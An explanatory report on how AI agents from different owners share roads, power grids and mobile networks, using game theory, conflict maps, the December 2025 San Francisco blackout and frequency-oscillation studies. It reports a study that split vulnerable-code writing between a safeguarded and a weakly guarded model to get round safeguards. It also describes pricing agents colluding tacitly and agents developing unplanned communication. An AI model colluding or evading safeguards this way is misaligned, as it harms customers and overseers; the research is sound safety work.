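# How AI agents with conflicting objectives can safely share critical infrastructure

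## What safe coexistence requires

AI systems that belong to different organisations increasingly share roads, power grids and factory floors, though nobody designed them to work together. In Austin, Texas, for example, Alphabet's Waymo has run a paid robotaxi service since March 2025. Amazon's Zoox put its cars on the same streets in March 2026 and Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public that September, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news item. The cars share lanes and junctions but cannot communicate with cars of other brands. In early November, a Waymo in the wrong lane left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

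Each of these cars is an *agent*, a system that observes, decides and acts on its own towards an objective. Some agents follow fixed rules, some learn from data, and some run on a language model. An agent's *owner* is the person or organisation that deploys it and whose objective it serves. The *system operator*, such as a grid operator, a road authority or a factory manager, runs the shared infrastructure. The system operator does not always have power over the agents that use the infrastructure. San Francisco manages its own streets, but the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates the robotaxi services on them, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

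Agents affect each other through the *shared state*, meaning the physical or digital quantities that several of them affect. Examples include lane space, radio capacity, and grid frequency (the rate at which alternating current oscillates). Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, so a battery that starts charging slightly lowers the frequency that every other controller on the grid measures. Two agents can therefore disturb each other even if they never exchange a message.

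Agents are *uncoordinated* when their makers designed and deployed them separately, with no shared plan and often no communication channel between them. Their objectives are *unaligned* when they conflict, even if each agent serves its owner faithfully. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use both terms in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* when they ask how such agents can share an environment without chaos or danger.

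### Failing an owner and failing together

Most writing on AI safety uses "alignment" to mean the fit between one system and the person it works for. Every car on a street can be aligned in this sense and traffic can still jam. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates alignment from the problem of cooperation between systems, using an example of two self-driving cars and two routes, a motorway and a beachfront road.

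Suppose the first passenger wants the sea view but the car takes the motorway. Sourbut and colleagues call this failure to serve the owner a problem of *control*. The agent may have the wrong objective, or it may have the right one but plan routes badly. Now suppose both passengers want the motorway, and their cars both take it and slow each other down. Neither car is defective, so this is a problem of *cooperation* instead.

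In this example, two cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a passenger, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each passenger by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better for its passenger by taking the motorway, whatever the other does. Its passenger gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes the beachfront. So both cars take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If they had taken different roads, one passenger would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4.

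The distinction matters most after something has gone wrong. An owner or maker can repair a control problem by retraining or fixing the agent. An investigator who treats a cooperation problem the same way will look for a fault that neither car has. The remedy for a cooperation problem is to change how the cars interact, through a rule, a price, a message or a decision by the system operator.

### Four tests

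"Coexist safely" bundles at least four demands, and a system can meet one while it fails another.

A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens, such as a collision or an overloaded line. A *liveness property* is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as every vehicle getting through a junction. The terms come from computer science, where a program can satisfy a safety property without satisfying a liveness property if it never gives a wrong answer but also never gives any answer. An observer can identify the second at which a collision violated a safety property, but a queue that has not cleared might still clear, so an operator has to set a deadline to measure liveness.

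*Efficiency* is the share of the achievable benefit that the agents together obtain. In the two-route example, they obtain an average of 3 out of a possible 4. Efficiency is harder to measure on real roads, but the share of miles driven empty is a partial measure. Nearly half the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Some of these miles are unavoidable because a car must reach its next rider, but an empty car takes up as much road space as a full one.

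*Fairness* concerns who gets the benefit and who bears the burden. The split of 6 and 2 is the most efficient outcome in the example, but it gives one passenger three times what the other gets. Taking turns would give each of them 4 on average without lowering the total, though fair arrangements don't generally avoid such a loss. Somebody has to choose the standard of fairness, because no instrument can settle it.

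The difference between safety and liveness is most visible when a fleet stops. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars follow a fixed rule of treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before they go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo's data list 1,593 stoppages, a count that covers stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*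 (2026).

A car that stands still at a junction will not drive into anyone, so a frozen fleet would pass a test that measured only such collisions. The autonomous vehicles that froze in San Francisco failed the liveness test, which requires agents to keep making progress, and their failure became a safety problem for other people. A city filing describes three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. There may have been more, because the city says in the filing that its records cannot give a comprehensive view.

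Stopping can also endanger people in or near the car, depending on where it is and what is coming up behind it. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan. Police quoted by Firstpost blamed a system failure and reported no injuries, but Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and cars stranded on an expressway, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

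### Equilibrium

The San Francisco and Wuhan cases each involved one company's fleet. When there are several owners, what each can gain by acting differently from the rest also matters. The standard tool for analyzing this is the *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Two tables with invented numbers show why an equilibrium may be harmless or ruinous. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent named on the left, and the second is the payoff to the agent named at the top.

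Two cars approach each other on a road with no markings:

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers approaching each other have the same interests. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, both keeping right is another, and neither is better. Choosing at random with even odds is a third equilibrium, but a much worse one, because the drivers choose different sides half the time. Their only difficulty is choosing the same side, which a convention solves with almost no effort.

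Now two delivery companies charge their vans overnight behind one transformer. Each charging controller can pace itself or draw full power. If both draw full power, the transformer's protection cuts the supply for part of the night. The payoffs are the numbers of vans ready by morning:

| | Depot B paces | Depot B draws full power |
|---|---|---|
| **Depot A paces** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| **Depot A draws full power** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

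The depots have mixed motives, since they share an interest in keeping the supply on but each also gains at the other's expense. Depot A has more vans ready at full power whether depot B paces (40 rather than 30) or also uses full power (20 rather than 10), and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both use full power and have 40 vans ready in total, instead of the 60 they would have if both paced. An agreement to pace does not hold by itself, because either depot gains by breaking it.

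Sourbut and colleagues prove that owners can suffer arbitrarily large losses even when their agents serve them perfectly. This can happen in a game with just two agents, two actions each, and a single equilibrium.

An equilibrium shows only which strategies the incentives favour, not whether or when agents will adopt them. A charger with fixed rules keeps the same strategy until its owner notices that the neighbour's vans are always ready and changes the setting. A learning controller may find the same setting sooner, without anyone deciding to change it.

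### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The two tables correspond to two of the three failure types in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

*Miscoordination* is a failure among agents with the same objective, as when one car keeps left and the other right. To test a version of it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the US practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian practice of pulling left. A second model described road scenes to the pair, and each chose an action. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained copies failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The models are now old and the experiment deliberately gave them conflicting rules, so that figure doesn't predict the failure rate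 on real roads. The result is still useful because each model had learned a good rule.

*Conflict* is a failure among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. The term is broader here than in everyday use, covering any outcome that the agents could improve for at least one of them without making another worse off. The two depots at 20 vans each are in conflict in this sense, although neither is hostile. Hammond and colleagues also report a simulation study by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but greater skill alone does not change the payoffs.

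*Collusion* is cooperation where the system depends on competition. For example, if several battery owners sell power into a local market and their pricing agents all keep prices high, the agents are cooperating at the customers' expense.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. Agents with the same objective can solve their problem by communicating, since one can announce its move and the others have no reason to doubt it. Announcements are less reliable between depots competing for power, because a controller that says it will limit its draw gains by drawing full power anyway. Between sellers, a new communication channel may itself be a risk, because it could help them collude. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

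Real cases fall between the types. Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on the same road as having nearly the same objective, because a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by pushing ahead. This is right for collisions, but less convincing when two cars meet on a street too narrow for them to pass, where both lose by waiting but each does better if the other reverses.

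### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Certifying each agent separately is not enough to make shared infrastructure safe. The simplest reason is that agents can each stay within their own limits and still exceed a shared one. If ten chargers, each limited to 50 kilowatts, share a transformer rated for 400 kilowatts, they can overload it by drawing 500 kilowatts together. Inspecting a single charger cannot reveal this risk, because it depends on the chargers' combined draw and the transformer's rating.

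Precautions also add up when many agents take them together. It is sensible for a single robotaxi to ask remote staff for confirmation at a dark traffic signal. During the San Francisco blackout, however, a whole fleet drew on the same staff at once, and staff time turned out to be another shared resource. Waymo writes that it set up these checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

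AI models can also combine their abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2024), who split the task of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Together the models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either alone. Because a person deliberately divided the work, the result is better evidence about misuse than about accidents on a grid, but testing either model alone would have missed the combined ability.

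Hammond and colleagues (2025) criticized developers for testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, lists multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes practices for multi-agent systems as still being researched, and holds that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

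### What is in operation

The firmest figures come from transport. Waymo's driverless service reached 14 US cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 300 in Austin, as reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Hubbard reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September. The cars' makers train them on driving data and add fixed rules, such as the four-way stop. A fleet's behaviour changes when the company sends out an update.

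Recent work on energy and manufacturing describes expected uses of agents more than it counts existing ones. Li and colleagues "envision" learning agents that let utilities and households that generate power manage a grid together. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues expected agents to manage energy in the near future, and described existing groups of advanced agents as rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. Much of the automation already on power grids follows fixed rules. For example, an inverter, which connects a solar panel or battery to the grid, typically uses a preset formula to adjust its output to voltage and frequency. Bengio and colleagues report that deployment of agents in general, including those that run on language models, rose sharply during 2025, though doubts about reliability and security still hold back adoption.

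The mix of agents will keep changing. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, point out that AI models change within days or weeks, whereas robots, vehicles and industrial machines can stay in service for decades. A robot that a factory manager approves in spring may be controlled by a different agent by summer.

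## Finding where agents affect one another

An operator cannot limit, price or referee interactions between agents without knowing where they occur. The owners seldom have this information, because each knows only its own agent. The system operator can draw up a map in six steps:

1. List the shared quantities, starting with those that cause harm when they go out of range.
2. For each quantity, list the agents that change it and the agents that read it.
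3. Note how often each agent acts.
4. Estimate the *loop delay*, the time between an agent's action and the moment its measurements show the effect.
5. Write down each agent's owner and objective.
6. Find out who can override each agent, and how long an override takes.

The map should include agents that only read a quantity, because they may respond by changing something else and so pass a disturbance on. Speed and delay matter because an agent that acts again before it can measure the effect of its first action may correct the same error twice.

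### Three classes of conflict

Mobile network engineers have made detailed maps like this. In an open radio access network, a mobile operator can run control apps from several vendors, called *xApps*, on the same base stations. Each xApp adjusts settings such as transmission power to improve outcomes such as the rate of dropped calls. Some xApps follow fixed rules and others learn. They act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while a slower type of app works on timescales above a second, according to *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, a survey of 106 papers by Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026).

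*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes the map as three lookup tables. The first shows which apps use each setting, the second which outcomes each setting affects, and the third which apps manage each outcome. When an outcome misses its target, software checks the network's log for settings that have just changed and uses the tables to work out which apps are in conflict.

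The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz complain that its definitions are unclear and give their own examples.

In a *direct* conflict, two agents give different values to the same setting. For example, one xApp might raise a cell's transmission power to keep moving callers connected while another lowers it to adjust coverage. On a power grid, a home battery might take orders from both the household's bill-saving app and a company that sells reserve power to the grid. If one orders it to charge while the other orders it to discharge, at least one order will fail.

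In an *indirect* conflict, agents change different settings that affect the same outcome. When the coverage app tilts an antenna, more calls may drop, although the app responsible for dropped calls has no control over the tilt. Similarly, a transformer controller and a solar inverter can undo each other's effect on the voltage on a street, the first by changing the transformer's ratio and the second by changing its own output.

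In an *implicit* conflict, one agent's action degrades another's objective through a link that nobody has recorded. Suppose one xApp relieves a crowded cell by moving users to neighbouring cells, while an energy-saving xApp turns down the power in those neighbours. The users who moved get a weak signal and more failed handovers. On the roads, a robotaxi company's dispatching agent might send empty cars to wait in a side street that buses use. The bus company's scheduling agent detects the delays and allows the buses more time, but it has no information about the cause.

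Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on which relations between settings and outcomes are already known. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) classifies a conflict as implicit if the observed effect is missing from those relations. The same conflict can therefore be implicit for one operator and indirect for another with a more complete record of them. Once an engineer finds the missing relation and adds it to the record, the next occurrence is classified as indirect.

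The classes also differ in when an operator can detect them. A direct conflict is visible in the commands themselves, before they take effect. The O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes software that records recent requests for each setting and warns an app that is about to contradict one. It covers only direct conflicts and leaves indirect ones for later, since they require knowledge of how settings are related. An implicit conflict shows up only as a bad result with no known cause. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues find that implicit conflicts are the least studied and that the field lacks labelled data on conflicts.

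Scale also makes conflicts hard to find, because a single cell can have more than 2,000 adjustable settings. Wadud and colleagues calculate that with only 20 xApps and 5 shared settings, the software must check about 10,000 combinations (20² × 5²) in every control interval. Their machine-learning models classified conflicts with near-perfect accuracy, 3.2 times faster than rules did. However, they tested the models on synthetic data and simulations, so the result is better evidence that the models are fast on known kinds of conflict than that they can find unknown links.

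Unlike most system operators, a mobile operator chooses which apps to install, and its controller logs every change they make. This helps because the vendors are unlikely to coordinate: *QACM* (2024) notes that they typically do not share information with one another. A road authority has no such log for the cars on its streets. It can still use the three classes, but it has to get much of the map from the cars' owners or infer it from incidents.

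### The charging chain

Even one electric car charging at home can add several agents to the map. Li and colleagues describe four learning agents from the battery to the grid. A battery manager in the car restricts charging to make the battery last longer. A wall charger tries to charge at maximum power when the price is good or a trip is coming up. A building controller adjusts appliances to the occupants' habits, and a utility's forecaster predicts demand.

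Suppose the car is in the garage of a block of flats. The battery manager serves the carmaker, which has guaranteed the battery. The wall charger serves the driver, the building controller serves the landlord, and the forecaster serves the utility, which uses its forecasts to set the next day's prices. The owners, times and overrides in this table are illustrative.

| Shared quantity | Agents that change it | Agents that read it | How often they act | Loop delay | Who can override |
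|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging power | Battery manager, wall charger | Battery manager, wall charger, building controller | Every few seconds | Seconds | Driver, by unplugging; landlord, at the circuit breaker |
| Charge in the battery | Battery manager, wall charger | Battery manager, wall charger | Every few seconds | Minutes to hours | Driver, by charging elsewhere |
| Building's total demand | Building controller, wall charger, battery manager | Building controller, forecaster | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for the controller, a day for the forecaster | Landlord; grid operator in an emergency |
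| Next day's prices | Forecaster | Wall charger, building controller | Once a day | A day | Utility, within the regulator's rules |

The first row contains a direct conflict, since two agents with different owners set the charging power. Ordinary wall chargers already resolve it: the charger signals the most that the car may draw, and the car can draw less, so the lower limit applies. This protects the wiring and the battery but can leave the car without enough charge for the trip. A charger that has planned four cheap hours at 11 kilowatts would deliver 44 kilowatt-hours. If the battery manager accepts only 6 kilowatts, the car gets 24 kilowatt-hours, and the driver may not find out until the morning.

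The third row contains an indirect conflict. The building controller heats the flats at 2 a.m. because electricity is cheap, and the wall charger starts charging the car for the same reason. Heating and charging are separate settings, but doing both at once may exceed the limit of the building's grid connection.

The building and the utility are in implicit conflict. Li and colleagues point out that frequently changing building settings can produce demand patterns that differ from those in the utility's load models. The building controller does not measure the forecaster's errors, and the forecaster has no access to the thermostat settings. The forecasts may get worse even while each system works well by its own measure.

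The last two rows also form a loop in which prices change the building's demand, demand changes the next forecast, and the forecast changes prices. The map does not show whether this loop will stabilize. No one in the last column can override the whole chain. The landlord can switch off the charger but cannot change the price, and the utility can change the price but does not control the battery manager.

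### From the substation to the street

A map that covers only one sector would miss some of the most serious links. Li and colleagues write the general case as an equation in which the next state of one environment depends on its present state, the actions taken in it, and the actions taken in another environment. In a city, for example, the next state of the streets depends partly on actions taken on the power grid.

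Records from several organisations make it possible to check this idea against the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which no AI agent caused. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event December 20, 2025 Direct Cause Evaluation* (2026), an engineering report for the utility PG&E, attributes an electrical flash at the Mission substation at about 1:04 p.m. to the failure of an insulating board. The fire that followed contributed to an outage that affected more than 120,000 customers at its peak. Other districts had been losing power since around 9:40 a.m., according to SFist (2025), so not every dark traffic signal can be traced to the substation.

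Waymo (2026) gives its own timeline in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. It detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars crossed them without notable trouble for hours. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling cars because its depots had lost power. Requests to remote staff didn't begin to far exceed the usual level until about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

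On a map, the link from dark signals to stopped cars therefore runs through the remote staff. Axios reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, which could have created a second link by cutting cars off from remote help. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow responses to the volume of requests, so the phone link belongs on the map as an unconfirmed possibility for that day.

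The city's evidence comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 the Saturday before. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo that was in their way. The chain of events that began at the substation had thus affected the emergency response there, although nobody has shown that this car delayed the return of power.

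The accounts disagree in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, whereas SFMTA found at least four. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused cars with stops. Waymo counted 1,593 stops and only 829 cars operating in the affected area. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo reports that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, which is consistent with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long the cars blocked traffic, so nobody outside the company can say. It also withheld the ratio of remote staff to cars, which an operator would need most to predict another backlog.

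The override column would have been the weakest part of a map drawn up that morning. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended new rides, but this did not immediately clear its cars from the streets, and reports of incidents peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m.

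California has since strengthened that column. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to autonomous vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. Some provisions take effect in stages. The rules address slow communication, but ordering vehicles to leave does little if they cannot move.

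An energy problem can disrupt traffic even without a power cut. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July in 2026. A city's traffic map should therefore include the charge in a fleet's batteries.

### Searching the map for hazards

A map shows where agents can affect one another, and the operator still has to work out what could go wrong there. One method is to start from known mechanisms and look for places where they could operate. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, do this for a smart grid, a power grid in which software agents help manage supply and demand. They work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. They first describe the grid's main components, using a diagram language they call Agentology, and then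 construct four patterns that could emerge from the agents' interaction:

- Trading agents herd together and make the market volatile.
- Agents keep energy prices high through *tacit collusion*, without any agreement to do so.
- Different kinds of AI agents interact in ways that make the market chaotic.
- Agents develop a form of communication that nobody designed.

Three of the four patterns arise in the energy market and spread through the price. An engineer who listed only voltages, frequencies and line loads would leave the price out. The fourth pattern is a reason to list any channel that could carry a signal, even one designed for another purpose. The study is exploratory, and its scenarios show what could happen but not how often.

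For estimating likelihood, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a toolkit from Australia's Gradient Institute. It concerns agents that run on large language models. They list six ways in which a group of these can fail:

- One agent's errors spread to others.
- Messages between agents go astray or get misread.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
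- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or intend.
- Agents with mixed motives each act sensibly and get a poor joint result.

They recommend five techniques. For instance, an operator worried about the wall charger and the building controller could *simulate* a winter week with both agents running, then study *observational data* from a building that already has them. *Benchmarking against a baseline* would compare the results with those of the same building on a fixed charging timetable. In *red teaming*, people would try to provoke a failure, perhaps with a false price signal. *Capability benchmarking* would test whether each agent has the skills the arrangement relies on, such as predicting how the other will respond to a price change.

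Reid and colleagues don't trust any of these techniques alone, because a test may not measure what it is supposed to. They advise combining several and testing in stages, with the agents exposed to more real consequences as the evidence improves. In the garage, this would mean testing first in simulation, then with a few cars, and only later in the whole building.

Reid and colleagues assume in their toolkit that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. That is true for a factory manager who buys every robot on the floor, but a road authority cannot put rival companies' driving software into one simulation unless the companies cooperate. Reid and colleagues leave agents with separate owners to future work, although most of their techniques would still apply if the owners shared enough access and data.

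### When the agents learn or change

Some links on a map come from physics and others from software. Charging a car always adds to the demand on a transformer, whatever controls the charger. But whether the charger responds to tomorrow's price depends on its program. An update or further learning can create, reverse or remove the link between price and charging overnight. Li and colleagues stress that agents from different developers continue to learn and update after deployment, each in response to others that are also changing.

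The San Francisco case includes such a change. Waymo now has a system that marks a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests to remote staff. A map from December 2025 would therefore overstate the link between dark traffic signals and the staff's workload. It would also omit the blackout marker, a new input that the cars share. If the marker were wrong, many cars could misjudge their surroundings at once.

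Learning can also change which data an agent uses. A building controller may learn that the charger's power draw predicts when a resident will leave, and use it to time the heating. Neither owner has approved this link, and it may not appear in any document. Past data may not reveal it either. Wadud and colleagues note that hundreds of radio measurements change together, so engineers often cannot tell which setting caused a decline that appears seconds later.

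An operator can limit the damage by dating every software-dependent entry, recording the software version it applies to, and checking it again after an update. Agents that learn continuously have no update to trigger the check, so the operator needs to repeat it on a schedule or when measurements show a change in behaviour.

Incident records help find links that nobody predicted. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) uses a record with six fields: the time, the app that acted, the app it affected, the setting that changed, the outcome that got worse, and the class of conflict. A road or grid operator could use the same fields, leaving the acting agent blank until an investigation identifies it. Several records with no acting agent soon after a software update would be a good reason to redraw that part of the map.

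## Predicting oscillation and synchronised behaviour

Loop delay and *loop gain* determine whether a loop like the one between prices and demand in the charging chain will settle. Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each time the agents react to one another. The disturbance fades if the gain is below 1, but if the gain is above 1 it grows with each round, even when every agent is stable on its own.

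### A price loop with 10 agents and with 30

Suppose a local market sets its price, in euros per megawatt-hour, at 20 + 0.05 × demand in megawatts (MW). Total demand would be 2,000 MW at a price of zero, and each agent follows a fixed rule that cuts its demand in the next round by 1 MW for each euro of the current price. With 10 agents, the market balances at 1,200 MW and €80, because that demand sets that price, which leads to the same demand in the next round. With 30 agents, it balances at 560 MW and €48.

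Now something pushes demand 80 MW above the balance point for a single round:

| Round | Demand with 10 agents (MW) | Demand with 30 agents (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 640 |
| 1 | 1,160 | 440 |
| 2 | 1,220 | 740 |
| 3 | 1,190 | 290 |
| 4 | 1,205 | 965 |

The extra 80 MW raises the price by €4 in both cases. Ten agents respond by cutting 40 MW in total, which leaves demand 40 MW too low. In the next round demand is 20 MW too high, and the error continues to halve each round. Thirty agents cut 120 MW, 1.5 times the original disturbance, and the error grows by 50% each round.

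The loop gain is the price rise per megawatt (0.05) times the total cut in demand per euro (1 MW for each agent), which equals the number of agents divided by 20. One agent has a gain of 0.05 and would pass a stability test. With 20 agents the gain is exactly 1, so a disturbance neither grows nor fades.

The oscillation stops growing when it reaches a physical limit. In round 5 the formula gives the 30 agents a negative demand, so in practice they buy nothing. The price falls to €20, demand jumps to 1,400 MW, the price rises to €90, and demand drops to zero again. Demand then alternates between 0 and 1,400 MW, even though every agent is still buying less when power is expensive, as its owner wants.

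Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012) proved a general result of this kind in *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing*. They modelled a grid that passes wholesale prices straight on to consumers. The market settles if the ratio of consumers' price elasticity (the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price) to producers' stays below 1. As the ratio rises, prices may become more volatile and eventually unstable. In the example, each agent changes its demand by 1 MW for each euro change in price and producers change their supply by 20 MW, so the ratio is again the number of agents divided by 20. Batteries and smart appliances make demand more elastic, so equipment that helps to balance the grid can also raise the loop gain.

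The agents in the example respond to the last price as if no other agent would. An agent that expected the others to cut demand would cut less itself. But it would need a good estimate of how many others there were and how strongly they would respond, and agents with separate owners seldom have one.

### Why delay makes it worse

Delay can make a stable loop unstable by leading agents to correct the same error twice. Suppose 50 agents share the market, and each moves halfway towards its new target in each round. Half steps reduce the loop gain from 2.5 to 0.75, so disturbances fade. If prices then reach the agents one round later and nothing else changes, a disturbance grows by about 12% a round on average.

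Physical loops behave in the same way. The power supplies in a data centre draw constant power, so when the grid voltage falls they draw more current, which can reduce the voltage further. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, simulated a 1-gigawatt data centre on grid connections of different strengths. When they weakened the connection from 6 to 2 gigavolt-amperes, the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away, fell from 0.227 to 0.150. The data centre remained stable in every case they accepted as feasible, but with less margin. A vendor's test on a strong grid is therefore poor evidence of how the equipment will behave on a weak one. Researchers have also proved that control apps on a mobile network can drive each other into oscillation.

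### Acting at the same moment

Agents can also overload a system without reacting to one another if something makes them act at the same time. Power grids rely on this not happening. In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) call the principle *load diversity*, meaning that individual demands spike at different times and largely cancel out. Engineers measure it with the diversity factor, the sum of all customers' individual peaks divided by the group's peak. On residential lines it is typically between 1.4 and 3.0, so the group's peak is roughly 30–70% below the sum of the individual peaks.

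Bashir and colleagues distinguish correlation from synchronisation. A heatwave makes a whole city use more air conditioning, so demand is correlated. But the compressors still switch on and off at different moments, because buildings and thermostats differ.

A shared clock, price or threshold makes agents act at the same time. If 10,000 car chargers each start drawing 7 kW when a cheap tariff begins at midnight, demand jumps by 70 MW. Thresholds can have the same effect. In Germany, large numbers of solar inverters were set to disconnect at the same grid frequency, 50.2 Hz.

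Agents may also pull one another into step. The standard mathematical description is the Kuramoto model, which Mehta and Meyn (2025), in *Functional role of synchronization*, use as the starting point for a survey. It describes N oscillators, each going round its own cycle:

rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + (κ/N) × Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + noise

Here θᵢ is oscillator i's position in its cycle, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and κ is the strength of the coupling between oscillators. The sine term speeds up an oscillator that is slightly behind the others and slows one that is slightly ahead. Each oscillator keeps roughly to its natural speed until κ exceeds a critical value, when they lock to a common speed. This critical value is higher when the natural speeds are more varied, so variety helps prevent synchronisation.

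A household water heater is an oscillator of this kind, since its thermostat heats the water to an upper temperature and lets it cool to a lower one. Grid operators would like to use large numbers of heaters as energy storage by sending them a common signal. Mehta and Meyn warn that without careful design the heaters might synchronise and cause massive surges in demand. The threshold in the model is another reason for caution, because an operator could strengthen the signal several times without trouble and then cause serious trouble with the next increase.

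### The one-minute pattern in grid frequency

A shared clock already affects power grids around the world. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) analysed frequency records from grids in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia and found a pattern that repeats exactly once a minute. European grids also have well-known patterns at 15 and 60 minutes, because traders buy electricity in fixed blocks and scheduled generation changes abruptly when a new block starts. The one-minute pattern had no agreed explanation.

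To see the shape of the repeating pattern, Hartmann and colleagues split the grid frequency records into one-minute segments and averaged the frequency at each second of the minute, usually over an hour. This largely cancelled out random fluctuations. The frequency typically dropped at the start or during the first half of the minute, meaning that demand exceeded generation at that point. The pattern did not drift over several years. A natural oscillation of the grid would be unlikely to keep time so precisely, so they looked for devices that follow a clock.

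Frequency measurements from local distribution networks ran slightly ahead of those from the high-voltage transmission grid, which suggested that the source was local. The researchers then used more than 80 power meters on the campus of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and found a variation in power that repeated every minute only at transformers that served an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that keeps computers running during a power cut. Inside one UPS, they recorded a brief spike of current at the battery every minute, which the manufacturer confirmed was a self-test. They traced the resulting variation in power through the campus transformers to the connection with the public 110-kilovolt grid.

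Mallorca provides similar evidence. The island's grid frequency showed no one-minute pattern in late 2019 but a clear one in 2025, after companies had installed large batteries in the Balearic Islands.

In Nordic grid data from 2015 to 2020, the pattern's amplitude regularly exceeded 10 millihertz. That is small compared with the standard 50 Hz, but the Nordic reserves that correct frequency have no deadband, meaning no range of small deviations that they ignore. The pattern therefore regularly activates them, and it adds to any other deviation that happens at the same time.

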